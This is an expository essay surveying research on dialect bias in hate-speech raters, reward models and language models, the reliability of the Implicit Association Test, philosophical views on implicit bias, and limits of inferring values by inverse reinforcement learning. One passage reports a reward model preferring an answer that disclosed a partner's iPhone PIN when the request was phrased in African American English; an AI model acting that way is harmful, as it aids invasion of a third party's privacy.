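Early evidence about raters and dialect comes from hate-speech filters. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) examined two sets of crowdworker-labeled tweets, one of about 25,000 and one of about 100,000. The more a tweet's wording resembled African American English (AAE), the more likely raters were to have called it offensive (a correlation of 0.42) or abusive (0.35). Sap and colleagues then trained a classifier on each set. Among tweets that raters had not called offensive, the classifier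 trained on the smaller set wrongly flagged 46.3% of those in AAE and 9.0% of those in English typical of white users. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) found systematic racial bias in classifiers trained on five such datasets.

A developer who looked only at accuracy would have missed the problem, because the first classifier agreed with the raters on 94.3% of AAE tweets and only 87.5% of the others. With so many false alarms on AAE tweets, it could reach 94.3% only if raters had called at least 88% of those tweets offensive. That share is probably so high partly because the people who compiled the dataset began by searching for terms from a hate-speech database.

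Tweets in the two dialects might differ in content, so the correlation doesn't prove that raters misjudged anyone. Sap and colleagues therefore had separate groups of raters label 1,351 tweets under different instructions. In 42.5% of their ratings of AAE tweets, raters given no information about dialect judged that the tweet could offend someone. The figure fell to 33.1% when the instructions identified the dialect, and to 30.1% when raters were asked to consider the author's likely race. Considering race also made raters less likely to find the tweets offensive themselves.

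Some raters had evidently misunderstood what they read. The same word can be an insult from an outsider and a greeting among friends, and the text alone doesn't show who is speaking. These raters are like the recruiter who corrects a decision on a second look. Sap and colleagues acknowledge that others may just have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. About three-quarters of the raters were white.

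A follow-up, *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), found that people who scored highly on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAE as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. A note about dialect would probably change these raters' labels less than other raters', because their labels already match their beliefs. Averaging everyone's ratings in a dataset mixes these beliefs with other raters' misunderstandings.

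### Reward models given text in AAE

Reward models have a similar problem, though its size is uncertain. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 of them on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, before and after a rule-based program translated the prompts and answers into AAE. All 17 picked the better answer less often after translation, by four percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12.

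The errors can affect safety. One reward model correctly preferred a refusal when the prompt asked in standard English for a partner's iPhone PIN, but when the prompt was "What my partner iPhone PIN?", it preferred the answer that gave the number.

All 17 reward models also scored answers lower after a program had translated them into AAE. But Mire and colleagues got mixed results with 2,365 pairs of texts in which people had written both versions. Six models scored standard English significantly higher, nine scored AAE higher and two showed no significant difference. Unnatural translations may explain part of the contrast, since AAE speakers had rated similar translations of social media posts as only moderately natural. But the human-written texts were mostly tweets without a prompt, and reward models are not built to score those. The evidence that reward models make more mistakes with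 AAE is therefore stronger than the evidence that they penalize it.

Even when the prompt was in AAE, every model gave a higher score to a reply in standard English. Users may not object to that. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAE speakers rated a chatbot that used AAE as less trustworthy than one that used standard English.

### Judging a speaker by dialect alone

Assistants also judge people who write in AAE. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, tested 12 language models with a technique from linguistics in which listeners judge the same message in two dialects. One text began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its counterpart began "I am so happy". Without mentioning race, the researchers asked the models what a person who says such things tends to be, and recorded the probability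 of various adjectives as the next word.

The version with matched meanings used 2,019 pairs of tweets. An adjective's score is the average, across pairs, of ln(probability after AAE / probability after standard English). If "lazy" has a probability of 0.2% after the AAE text and 0.1% after the standard English text, that pair contributes ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The adjectives came from studies, beginning in 1933, that asked Americans which traits they associated with ethnic groups.

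The researchers also asked the models about African Americans directly. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), the preprint of the same paper, lists the strongest associations:

| | African Americans, named directly | Speakers of AAE, race not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | brilliant, passionate, musical, imaginative, artistic | lazy, aggressive, dirty, rude, suspicious |
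| GPT-4 | passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic, brilliant | suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude, ignorant |

The second column is more negative than any result from the human studies, including the 1933 study. Tests with Appalachian English and with garbled text showed that dislike of nonstandard writing doesn't explain this.

The dialect also affected the models' decisions. When Hofmann and colleagues asked the models to match speakers with occupations, the jobs most associated with AAE included cook, soldier and guard, while those least associated with it included psychologist, professor and economist. In invented trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, the models convicted 68.7% of the time when the text was in AAE and 62.1% when it was in standard English. When the defendant was already guilty of murder, they chose a death sentence over a life sentence 27.7%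 of the time for AAE and 22.8% for standard English. Courts don't decide cases this way, and nothing in a tweet would justify either verdict. The trials show that dialect can change a decision, but not how much it would matter alongside real evidence.

To see what preference training does, the researchers compared GPT-3, which had none, with GPT-3.5. On a scale from −2 to 2, the favorability of the direct associations rose from 0.22 to 1.05. The favorability of the dialect associations went from −1.15 to −1.03, a change that could easily be chance. The gap grew from about 1.4 points to 2.1. GPT-3.5 may differ from GPT-3 in other ways, so this comparison alone can't establish that preference training widened the gap.

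### Models from 2025

The dialect penalty persists in models released in 2025. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 models between January and March 2026, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models answered yes-or-no questions about short texts in AAE and standard English. All 19 were less likely to rate the AAE version as professional (by 77 percentage points on average) and its author as educated (69 points) or hireable (30.5 points, significant in 14 models).

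The first figure is weak evidence of prejudice, because many people would call any very informal text unprofessional, and Törnberg did not include an informal dialect associated with white speakers for comparison. The gap in hireability is harder to excuse. Names had the opposite effect, with all 19 models rating people with Black names as more hireable, by 3.1 points on average. That agrees with the audits in which most newer chat models favored Black names. Törnberg suggests that developers corrected the bias auditors look for, since a lower score for "Lakisha" is easier to spot than a penalty on a dialect. An employer who tested a screening model only with names could conclude that it favored Black applicants, although it might mark down those who write in AAE.

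The estimate of the penalty comes from only 35 pairs of texts, which Törnberg constructed to contain many features of AAE, so the penalty could be larger or smaller in ordinary writing. None of the models came out in 2026. Other tests had similar results, however. In *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (2026), which used 15 sentence pairs, Claude Haiku matched the AAE speaker with "janitor" 14 times and "software engineer" once. For standard English the split was eight to seven. In *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, Abdullah and Orji (2026) extended the method to judgments about housing and to two Nigerian varieties of English, and found that bias varied with both the racial identity and the prestige associated with a variety.

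A language model's dialect bias also depends on how a developer asks for ratings. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had three models rate tweets from 1 to 5 on traits such as intelligence and rudeness. All three rated AAE less favorably, and the gaps were generally larger when they rated both versions of a tweet together. For DeepSeek-V3, the average effect was about 52% larger. Reward models learn from side-by-side comparisons, so a developer who replaces human raters with a language model may be using it in the format in which it is most biased.

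In the side-by-side format, labeling the dialects in the prompt widened the gap further for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini, whereas similar information had made Sap and colleagues' human raters more lenient. Kondapally and colleagues see a conflict with Hofmann and colleagues' finding that models are more favorable when race is explicit. But the two tests measure different things, because Hofmann and colleagues' direct questions named a group of people and contained no text in dialect.

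### Association tests

The contrast between direct answers and indirect measures extends beyond dialect. Bai, Wang and colleagues tested it in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024), which PNAS published in 2025 under a different title. They adapted the implicit association test by giving a model a list of words and two groups, or two names that signal those groups, and telling it to assign each word to one of the two.

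*Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* calculates the score by adding the share of the first type of word that a model assigns to the first group to the share of the second type that it assigns to the second group, then subtracting 1. If a model gives John nine of ten office words and Sara eight of ten household words, the score is 0.9 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.7. An even split gives zero. Most of the models passed direct tests of bias but still made stereotyped associations. Bai and colleagues also found bias when they asked models to make decisions.

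Later work reports the same contrast. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2025) found explicit bias in all 12 cases tested for GPT-3 and in only one for GPT-4o, while implicit bias in the models' decisions increased over the generations. *Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) found little explicit stereotyping but significant implicit stereotyping in every model it covered, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

An association test is weaker evidence of bias than a biased decision. The model must choose between two names, and a stereotyped answer may reflect only which words tend to occur together in text. Models can also give a different judgment on a second pass. In *Could you be wrong* (2025), a prompt to reconsider led ChatGPT to point out the bias in its own associations. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning before answering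 reduces this bias in some cases. People's hasty and considered choices on social media differ in a similar way, though a model's first answer may not have the same cause as a person's.

### Raters or pretraining

A biased assistant could have learned its bias from raters or during pretraining, when it first learned from text. Testing a finished model can't show which, so researchers have to change one stage of training and keep the other the same.

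*Aligning to What?* (Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues, 2025) did this for dialect, measuring Llama 3 8B's associations before and after applying three methods of preference training. The model's associations with AAE kept the same overall pattern, while those with explicitly named racial groups changed more. The dialect associations therefore came mainly from pretraining, and they linked AAE with both very unfavorable and very favorable traits. The study used public preference data on a small model, and a company's much longer training might have more effect.

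*Aligned but Blind* (2025) compared versions of Llama 3 70B with the same pretraining. Preference training and related steps cut explicit bias from 49.6% of answers to 8.1%, but made the model more likely to associate the word "black" with guilt and weapons. The paper attributes the increase to reduced awareness of race, meaning that the model was less likely to treat the word as referring to people. When the prompts contained racial names, the trained models were less likely to make such associations. Later training can therefore strengthen an old association. These two experiments come close to the before-and-after test that the name audits lacked, but they measured associations instead of hiring decisions.

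In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from different pretrained models on the same Reddit ratings, counting the comment with more upvotes as the preferred one. They then added a phrase such as "I am a woman" to the start of an answer. A reward model based on Llama 2 and trained on legal advice preferred the answer with that phrase to the identical answer without it 98.8% of the time, and to the same answer beginning "I am a man" about 90% of the time.

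Before this training, the underlying models had different preferences. One favored "I am white" over "I am hispanic", and another did the opposite. Afterwards they all tended to favor "woman" and "black", so the bias must have come largely from the Reddit data. Models trained on Anthropic's comparisons of AI answers instead preferred answers with no such phrase, and preferred "white" to "black". These results don't prove that Reddit users favor women or Black people. Few legal answers begin by stating the author's sex or race, and a reward model may score an unusual opening differently for reasons unrelated to what voters thought of the group.

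Christian and colleagues used the same design and found that pretraining had a lasting influence. They trained reward models from Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma on identical comparisons, then used them to score every possible one-word answer to questions such as what is "the greatest thing ever". Reward models built on Llama gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement and freedom, and those built on Gemma to words about love and relationships. The pretrained models already differed in this way. The gap between Llama and Gemma narrowed with more data and had largely closed by about 100,000 comparisons, but a third family, Qwen, still differed from both. Other developers' reward models still showed a marked gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, perhaps because their training method preserves more of the original model.

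Kumar and colleagues' models converged after only about 10,000 comparisons per topic. One possible reason for the difference is that ratings quickly override a model's earlier leanings on matters where they contain a strong pattern, but have little effect on matters they rarely cover. Hofmann and colleagues explain dialect prejudice similarly. Web text contains both open racism and mockery of AAE. Developers filter out the open racism and train against it, but common preference datasets have no examples that teach a model to treat the two dialects equally.

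Raters' bias can also affect pretraining data. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research showing that AAE makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents in major training datasets, and that filters remove it disproportionately. If a filter learned from labels like those Sap and colleagues studied, the raters' reactions would affect the data used to train later models. Language models now do some of the labeling, and 18 of the 19 models Törnberg tested rated messages in AAE as more toxic than the same messages in standard English. A developer who trained a new hate-speech filter on these models' labels could reproduce the bias Sap and colleagues found in 2019, even without human raters.

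## Whether unintended discrimination expresses a person's values

When a rater labels a harmless tweet written in a dialect as offensive, the label doesn't show whether the rater misread the dialect or thinks badly of people who write that way. Since people may not know or admit what they think, psychologists have tried to measure attitudes without asking about them. Philosophers have argued over whether a bias that someone acts on but sincerely rejects is part of that person's values.

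### How the Implicit Association Test works

The psychologist Anthony Greenwald and two colleagues introduced the Implicit Association Test (IAT) in 1998. In the race version, faces and words appear on a screen one at a time, and the participant sorts each by pressing one of two keys. In one round, White faces share a key with pleasant words, and Black faces share the other key with unpleasant words. In another round, the faces swap keys. Someone who is faster when White faces share a key with pleasant words presumably associates the two more strongly.

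The score is roughly the difference between the average response times in the two rounds, divided by the standard deviation of all the participant's times. Suppose someone averages 730 milliseconds when White faces and pleasant words share a key, and 850 when Black faces and pleasant words do. If the standard deviation is 300, the score is 120 / 300 = 0.4. Project Implicit, a website that offers the test, would report this as a moderate preference for White people.

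A score of zero means equal speed. Greenwald and Lai (2020), in *Implicit Social Cognition*, admit that treating equal speed as equal association is "a leap", though they cite evidence for doing so. If zero means no preference, about 75% of participants in large online samples automatically prefer White people. The score is also relative, so it doesn't separate warmth toward one group from dislike of the other. By "implicit", Greenwald and Lai mean only that the researcher measured the attitude indirectly, not that the person is unaware of it.

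People can partly predict what the test will show about them. In an experiment that Greenwald and Lai describe, Adam Hahn and colleagues (2014) explained the test to participants and asked them to predict their results on five versions before taking them, such as Latino versus White people or celebrities versus ordinary people. The predictions were accurate enough to suggest some conscious access to the associations, and another of the group's studies suggested that participants were not just guessing how most people would score. Yet in the Airbnb experiment, people tended to overlook racial bias in their own ratings. Both findings can be true, because someone can know they feel a slight unease without knowing that it lowered a rating.

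### Scores that change from day to day

Greenwald and Lai pooled 58 estimates of the correlation between people's IAT scores on two occasions, and the average was 0.50. If scores follow a bell curve, someone who scores one standard deviation above average the first time has about a 28% chance of scoring below average the second time. Greenwald and Lai consider the test reliable enough for studying groups but not for diagnosing individuals.

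Elder, Wilson and Calanchini (2024) used statistical models to separate the processes behind people's responses on repeated race Implicit Association Tests. The processes that help people answer correctly were fairly stable within a person, but the associations the test is meant to measure were not. The data were not enough to tell whether the associations really change or the test measures them badly.

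Keith Payne and colleagues (2017) proposed that most of the systematic variation in implicit bias comes from situations, a view known as the "bias of crowds". A situation can be as brief as talking to a Black experimenter or as lasting as living in a particular state. If they are right, a recruiter's bias may reflect the office more than the recruiter. Their main evidence was that White residents' average implicit bias scores in each US state were very stable over ten years, even though individuals' scores fluctuate. But averaging thousands of scores cancels out random error, so the state averages would also be stable if bias were a lasting trait that the test measured poorly.

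Another large study, by Brian Nosek and Jeffrey Hansen, counts against the idea that the test mainly measures what other people think. Among more than 100,000 participants asked about 95 topics, people's own stated attitudes predicted their IAT scores, but their beliefs about what their culture thought did not. Nosek and Hansen still considered culture the most plausible source of the associations, so a person may have absorbed a bias from others and now hold it as their own.

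### Whether the scores predict or cause discrimination

In 2009 Greenwald and colleagues reported an average correlation of 0.236 between race IAT scores and discriminatory judgments or behavior. Oswald, Mitchell and colleagues (2013), in *Predicting Ethnic and Racial Discrimination*, put the figure at 0.148 and concluded that the test predicted discrimination no better than asking people about their attitudes. Greenwald (2015) attributed the difference mostly to which results each team counted. Greenwald's team had included correlations that theory or the researchers expected to be positive, while Oswald's had included many that no theory predicted. Counting only expected correlations can leave out failures, and counting irrelevant ones can dilute a real effect.

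Both correlations are small. If scores and behavior follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.148 means that about 55% of people with above-average scores also discriminate more than average, and a correlation of 0.236 means that about 58% do. With no correlation, it would be 50%. Greenwald argues that even small effects matter when they apply to many people or repeatedly to the same person.

Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues, again including Greenwald, had far more data in *Relationship Between the Implicit Association Test and Intergroup Behavior* (2018), from 217 research reports and 36,071 participants. In a model that included both IAT scores and stated attitudes, each made a small separate contribution to predicting behavior (0.14 for the IAT and 0.11 for stated attitudes, in standard deviations). However, the results varied so much between studies that no single figure describes them well.

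A person's score on an implicit measure can predict behavior without causing it. *A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures* (Patrick Forscher, Calvin Lai and colleagues, 2019) pooled 492 studies with more than 87,000 participants. Various procedures shifted people's scores, usually by less than 0.3 standard deviations, but had trivial effects on behavior. The changes in scores did not explain the changes in behavior that occurred. Most of the studies involved a single short session, so a larger or longer-lasting change in scores might have more effect.

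In *Anomalies in implicit attitudes research* (2021), the philosopher Edouard Machery combined these problems into a general critique, giving a pessimistic assessment of indirect measures' validity, reliability, predictive power and causal role. In *How Should We Think About Implicit Measures and Their Empirical "Anomalies"?*, Gawronski, Brownstein and Madva replied that the findings are anomalies only under the influential but long-contested view that the tests reveal stable, unconscious traits. They regarded a biased response as behavior, which can vary with a person's passing state. Machery remained unconvinced because the field had set out to measure hidden attitudes reliably and had failed. The reply may successfully defend the research, but it means giving up on using a score to learn what one individual is like, which is the use an employer or a court would most want to make of it.

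None of this casts doubt on evidence of discrimination in people's conduct. Bertrand and Mullainathan counted employers' calls, so the gap they found does not depend on the IAT. But the gap does not show what was going on in a recruiter's mind, and the IAT is not a reliable way to find out.

### Redefining merit to fit the candidate

In *Constructed Criteria*, Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen (2005) proposed one way that someone could believe in merit and still discriminate. Participants considered a man or a woman for the job of police chief, and the applicant was either streetwise with little formal education or educated but not streetwise. Participants considered education more important for the job when the man had it than when he didn't, but made no such adjustment for the woman. They did not see the man as more streetwise or better educated than a woman with the same description.

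When the job was professor of women's studies, participants shifted the hiring criteria in women's favor. In a third experiment, participants who committed to criteria before learning the applicant's gender did not discriminate. Participants who shifted the criteria toward men considered themselves more objective. In a 2007 paper, Uhlmann and Cohen reported that making people feel objective increased discrimination against women.

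A recruiter like this could honestly say they chose on merit every time. Each rejection has a respectable reason, and only a comparison of several decisions would show that the standard changed from one to the next.

But the original experiments were small, and their main results have not held up. In *Creative destruction in science*, Tierney, Hardy and colleagues repeated key parts of both papers with a larger sample, and Uhlmann helped lead the work. Male participants favored the female candidate for police chief by 0.128 standard deviations, and female participants showed no consistent preference. Making men feel objective raised their ratings of the woman. Of 194 scientists asked to predict the results, 184 expected men to discriminate against her. *Effects of self-perceived objectivity on hiring decisions* re-examined one of the 2007 experiments with male students in Japan and found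 no significant effects.

Some of the men in the replication may have been trying not to look sexist, since participants who had taken part in similar studies were more likely to favor the woman. Participants who strongly rejected sexist beliefs were also more likely to favor her. The replication is therefore weak evidence about how its participants would behave at work, but the original studies are no longer good evidence that evaluators shift their criteria toward men.

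The underlying idea, that people adjust their standards to suit a conclusion, has better support. In the replication, participants who saw themselves as highly objective favored criteria that suited the woman, the reverse of the original pattern. Tierney and colleagues also reanalyzed a large study in which people evaluated research comparing day care with care at home. Whatever they hoped to find, participants rejected the methods of studies that contradicted their beliefs, unless they had said beforehand which method was better. If recruiters behave similarly, they could shift their standards because they expect less of some applicants, without wishing to keep them out.

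An organization's stated values might also increase bias. In *The Paradox of Meritocracy in Organizations*, Castilla and Benard asked people with managerial experience to recommend bonuses for employees. When the company's stated values emphasized merit, participants recommended a larger bonus for a man than for an equally good woman. This may be because managers who think the system is fair examine their own choices less closely, but the failed replications make it harder to assume that feeling objective has this effect.

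### Whose attitude is it?

A hypothetical recruiter sincerely says that race should not matter. She calls back 10 of every 100 applicants with White names and 7 of every 100 equally qualified applicants with Black names. She has never seen these totals, and when asked why she rejected someone, she gives a reason unrelated to race.

One view is that the recruiter's bias is not her own, because she rejects it on reflection. Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) provides the usual model. It describes an addict who craves a drug but wants not to act on the craving. If he takes the drug anyway, Frankfurt holds that the craving he acts on is in an important sense not his own will. The recruiter likewise wants to treat people equally and would presumably get rid of the bias if she could.

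But unlike the addict, who struggles with a craving and gives in, the recruiter feels no conflict and endorses each refusal when she makes it. She hasn't seen the pattern she is supposed to reject, so this view relies on a guess about how she would react to it. A person's reflective judgments can also be morally worse than the impulses they condemn. Nomy Arpaly's *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003) discusses Huckleberry Finn, who believes he ought to turn in Jim, an escaped slave, but can't bring himself to do it. Huck would deserve no credit for his decency if only his reflective judgments counted as his own.

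The opposite view is that the bias is the recruiter's own because it affects what she notices and what she treats as a reason. Angela Smith, in *Responsibility for Attitudes* (2005), uses the example of forgetting a close friend's birthday. Nobody chooses to forget, but the friend may reasonably be hurt, because people tend to remember what they care about. The recruiter might see a six-month gap between jobs as a warning in one file and barely notice it in another. She uses the same judgment in the rest of her work, so it is hard to treat the result as something that merely happened to her.

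This argument can cover too many cases. The Louisiana judges who gave longer sentences after a football defeat were presumably also weighing the facts differently, but few people would say that the extra months expressed their values. An influence on a decision needs some further connection to the person before it counts as an expression of their values. The recruiter's callbacks look like part of her outlook if she also gives Black colleagues less help and doubts their work sooner, but more like the effect of the judges' bad mood if the gap appears only when she is rushing through files on a Friday evening.

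Eric Schwitzgebel rejects the choice between these views. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (2010), he treats a belief as a set of dispositions to speak, feel, reason and act in certain ways. His example is Juliet, a professor who sincerely argues that the races are equally intelligent but is more surprised when a Black student says something clever than when other students do. She has some of the dispositions that go with believing in equality and lacks others, so it isn't quite right to say either that she believes it or that she doesn't. On his view, there is no fact about what she really believes beyond how she behaves in various conditions.

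The recruiter is in a similar position, though how mixed her dispositions look depends on which applicants one counts. If she never favors a Black name, 97 of every 100 Black applicants get the same answer they would have received with a White name. But she would have refused 90 of the 100 under either name. Of the 10 she would have called back with a White name, she refuses three, or 30%, because of their names. Schwitzgebel's account fits the instability of IAT scores well, because it does not require a fixed attitude. It won't satisfy anyone who has to choose between the recruiter's word and her record, but it suggests examining the conditions in which the two agree. The film experiment with rushed and unhurried choices was a test of that kind.

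Tamar Gendler's *Alief and Belief* (2008) describes people who step onto a glass walkway high above a canyon. They believe it is safe, but they tremble because the sight of the drop triggers fear and an urge to retreat. Gendler calls such a cluster of image, feeling and impulse an "alief". It works by association and doesn't adjust to evidence as a belief should. On this account, a Black-sounding name might trigger unease and an urge to move on to the next file, even though the recruiter still believes in equality.

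Alief explains a hurried glance better than it explains a considered refusal with a paragraph of reasons. Some philosophers also argue that biases cannot be mere associations, because some experiments appear to change them in ways that association would not allow. Byrd (2019), in *What we can and can't infer about implicit bias from debiasing experiments*, finds this argument partly right. Implicit bias does seem to be associative, but it isn't necessarily unreflective. If so, the recruiter's bias could be an association that she can still influence to some extent by reflecting.

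Neil Levy, in *Neither Fish nor Fowl* (2015), places implicit attitudes between association and belief. He calls them "patchy endorsements", which enter into some inferences but not others. The recruiter's unease might combine with her knowledge that a job involves customers and lead her to conclude that an applicant is "not the right fit", as a belief could. But the unease might persist despite evidence that the Black staff she hired before did well with customers, while a belief should change in response. On Levy's account, the bias is more than a reflex, but it is too poorly connected to the rest of her thinking to count as her view of Black applicants.

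Levy's account seems to fit this recruiter best, because she gives reasons for her refusals but has never put those reasons together. The bias would also be more plausibly hers if she responded to the totals by finding a new justification for every refusal than if she agreed to have someone hide the names. A record of her past callbacks contains neither response, so any system that tries to infer her values from it would lack this evidence.

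### Responsibility is a separate question

Someone can be responsible for an act that does not express their values. A driver who never has the brakes checked doesn't want to hit anyone, but is still to blame if the brakes fail and cause a crash. Conversely, a person who grew up hearing only contempt for some group may act on values that are fully their own, yet deserve less blame than someone who had every chance to learn better.

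In *Responsibility for Implicit Bias* (2012), Jules Holroyd examines several reasons for excusing people like the recruiter, including that they did not choose the bias, are unaware of it and can't switch it off. Holroyd finds that none of these excuses people in general. People are responsible for many things they can't directly control, and they can often take indirect steps. The recruiter can't decide to stop feeling uneasy, but she can ask for files without names. Levy is more lenient, and argues that people usually aren't fully responsible for acts caused by attitudes so poorly integrated with the rest of their minds.

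In *Who's Responsible for This?* (2016), Natalia Washington and Daniel Kelly argue that blame also depends on a factor outside the recruiter's psychology, the knowledge available at the time. They compare people who evaluate job applicants with the same biases and good intentions, but at different times. Someone who did this before research on implicit bias existed had no way to know about the problem. Someone who does it now could easily find out, and ought to, because their job is to judge others. Two recruiters with identical values could therefore deserve different amounts of blame. The Commission for Racial Equality applied a similar standard at St George's when it criticized staff for not knowing what the admissions program contained.

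The doubts about the IAT don't remove this duty, because a recruiter can learn from correspondence audits that names affect callbacks, but they do affect how she could fulfill it. Forscher and colleagues' evidence suggests that if she took a short course designed to lower IAT scores, she would have little reason to think her decisions had changed, and that she would learn more by counting her callbacks.

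## Inferring values from behavior that people reject

Some AI researchers want systems to learn what people value by observing what they do. The main technique is inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a developer writes a reward function, which scores possible actions, and the system learns to act so as to earn a high total score. The inverse version starts from a record of someone's actions and looks for the reward function that best explains them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, note that a developer might prefer this to plain imitation because a reward function can carry over to situations the person never faced, and because a system that has one might pursue the person's goals better than the person does. A model that imitates a biased recruiter copies the bias, but one that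 learned what the recruiter was trying to achieve might not.

People make mistakes, so the method needs an assumption about how choices relate to rewards. The usual one is that people choose better options more often:

P(option) ∝ exp(β × expected reward)

The person chooses at random when β is zero and almost always picks the best option when β is very large. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, call this Boltzmann rationality. For two options it has the same form as the Bradley-Terry formula, so a reward model trained on raters' comparisons relies on the same assumption. The assumption allows for random mistakes, but methods that rely on it will treat a mistake someone makes repeatedly as a preference.

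### One gap, three recruiters

The hypothetical recruiter called back 10% of applicants with White names and 7% of equally qualified applicants with Black names. The log-odds of a callback are the logarithm of callbacks divided by refusals. For her they are ln(10/90) = −2.20 and ln(7/93) = −2.59, a drop of about 0.4. Suppose the drop equals *p* + *b*, where *p* is a preference she would endorse on reflection and *b* is a bias she would not. Several very different recruiters would produce the same record:

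| Recruiter | *p* | *b* | Actual callbacks for Black names | Callbacks if she acted only on what she endorses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committed bigot | 0.4 | 0 | 7% | 7% |
| Biased egalitarian | 0 | 0.4 | 7% | 10% |
| Supporter of affirmative action with a strong bias | −0.2 | 0.6 | 7% | 12% |

A system meant to serve the recruiter's values should act differently in each case, but the callbacks determine only the sum. A million more files would make the estimate of 0.4 more precise but wouldn't show how to divide it. The usual assumption allows only random errors, so it sets *b* to zero and treats all three recruiters as the bigot.

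Comparing rushed with unhurried choices, as in the film experiments, helps only a little. Suppose the drop is 0.5 when the recruiter has five minutes and 0.3 when she has fifteen. Haste adds 0.2, which belongs to *b* if she disowns what she does in a hurry. The other 0.3 could be a preference or a bias that persists when she slows down. In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg and colleagues point out that going beyond the slowest choices in the data requires a model of how bias changes with time. The drop could keep shrinking in a straight line and reach zero at 30 minutes, or it could already have leveled off at 0.3. Even the right curve would show only what she would choose with unlimited time, and those choices may still reflect biases she never notices.

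### Why simplicity does not help

Armstrong and Mindermann prove a more general result by modeling a person as a reward function and a "planner", which is everything that turns the reward into behavior, including biases. Even if an observer knew exactly what the person would do in every situation, any reward function would fit that behavior when paired with a suitable planner, such as one that produces that behavior whatever the reward. Whatever a system does for the person, its choice is at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake under some reward function that fits the behavior.

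Scientists often deal with such ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. By that measure, three absurd explanations of the recruiter do about as well as any explanation can:

- She is perfectly rational and wants exactly the callbacks she made.
- She wants nothing and acts out of habit.
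- She is perfectly irrational and always does what she wants least.

Each program needs little more than a description of the recruiter's behavior, which every explanation has to include. A realistic account must also specify how strong each bias is and when it appears, so it is probably longer. For any true account, there is also another of about the same length that reverses both the reward and the planner, so that the recruiter wants the opposite of what she really wants and fails to get it every time.

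The claim that realistic accounts are longer is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with informal arguments. They must also assume a "reasonable" programming language, since one could invent a language in which the true account is very short. But the simple example has the same problem without the conjecture or the assumption about language, because "all preference" and "all bias" each take one number to describe.

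Under this result, an observer can still infer people's values, but only by adding assumptions that their behavior doesn't supply, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. People evidently share many of these, since they often agree about when someone else is acting irrationally. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, give some examples. One is that a red-faced person shouting insults is probably angry and not having a good time. Another is a person's wish to "remove any unconscious prejudices and fears within me". If the recruiter has that wish and an observer treats it as authoritative, the whole 0.4 counts as bias. The observer can't learn from her callbacks that she has the wish or why it should be authoritative.

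Looking inside the decision-maker might also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who has a strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and judge from the cards that she will win. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and judge from his confident manner that he will. Someone who could read her decision procedure as a program would see whether it used the cards or Bob's manner. But they would have to know what each variable stands for, and nobody knows that for the human brain. The Implicit Association Test is a much cruder attempt to look inside the decision-maker, and it isn't reliable for individuals.

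### Building known errors into the model

Another approach is to specify in advance the kinds of mistakes people make. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the example of someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit. A model could predict this person's behavior very well and still be wrong about what they value.

Their program allows for false beliefs and for temptation. It represents temptation by dividing a reward *d* steps away by 1 + *kd*, so that nearer rewards count for more. In an invented town, Alice sets out for a vegetarian café, passes a donut shop on the way and goes in. Beth takes a longer route to the café that avoids the shop. If either of them had simply preferred donuts, she could have gone straight to another donut shop nearer her starting point. The program calculates how well many different combinations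 of tastes, beliefs, temptation and random error explain each route.

In one test, an agent ate at the donut shop on two trips out of three, yet the program gave a 0.59 probability that the agent preferred the café. A version that did not allow for temptation inferred a preference for donuts. People reason similarly. Evans and colleagues showed 120 people two trips that suggested a liking for the café, followed by either Alice's or Beth's route. People found it most plausible that Alice gave in to temptation and that Beth avoided it.

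The method works because temptation changes the route in a recognizable way. A bias against Black applicants might also change behavior recognizably. A recruiter who asks for files without names is doing much the same as Beth, and a model could learn from that request, though not from callbacks alone. However, the program makes a normative assumption that the café is the true preference because its total reward is higher without discounting for delay. Someone who believes in living for the moment could object to that.

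Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that any list of known biases may omit an important one. A system could instead try to learn people's biases and preferences together from data, but it would again face Armstrong and Mindermann's problem.

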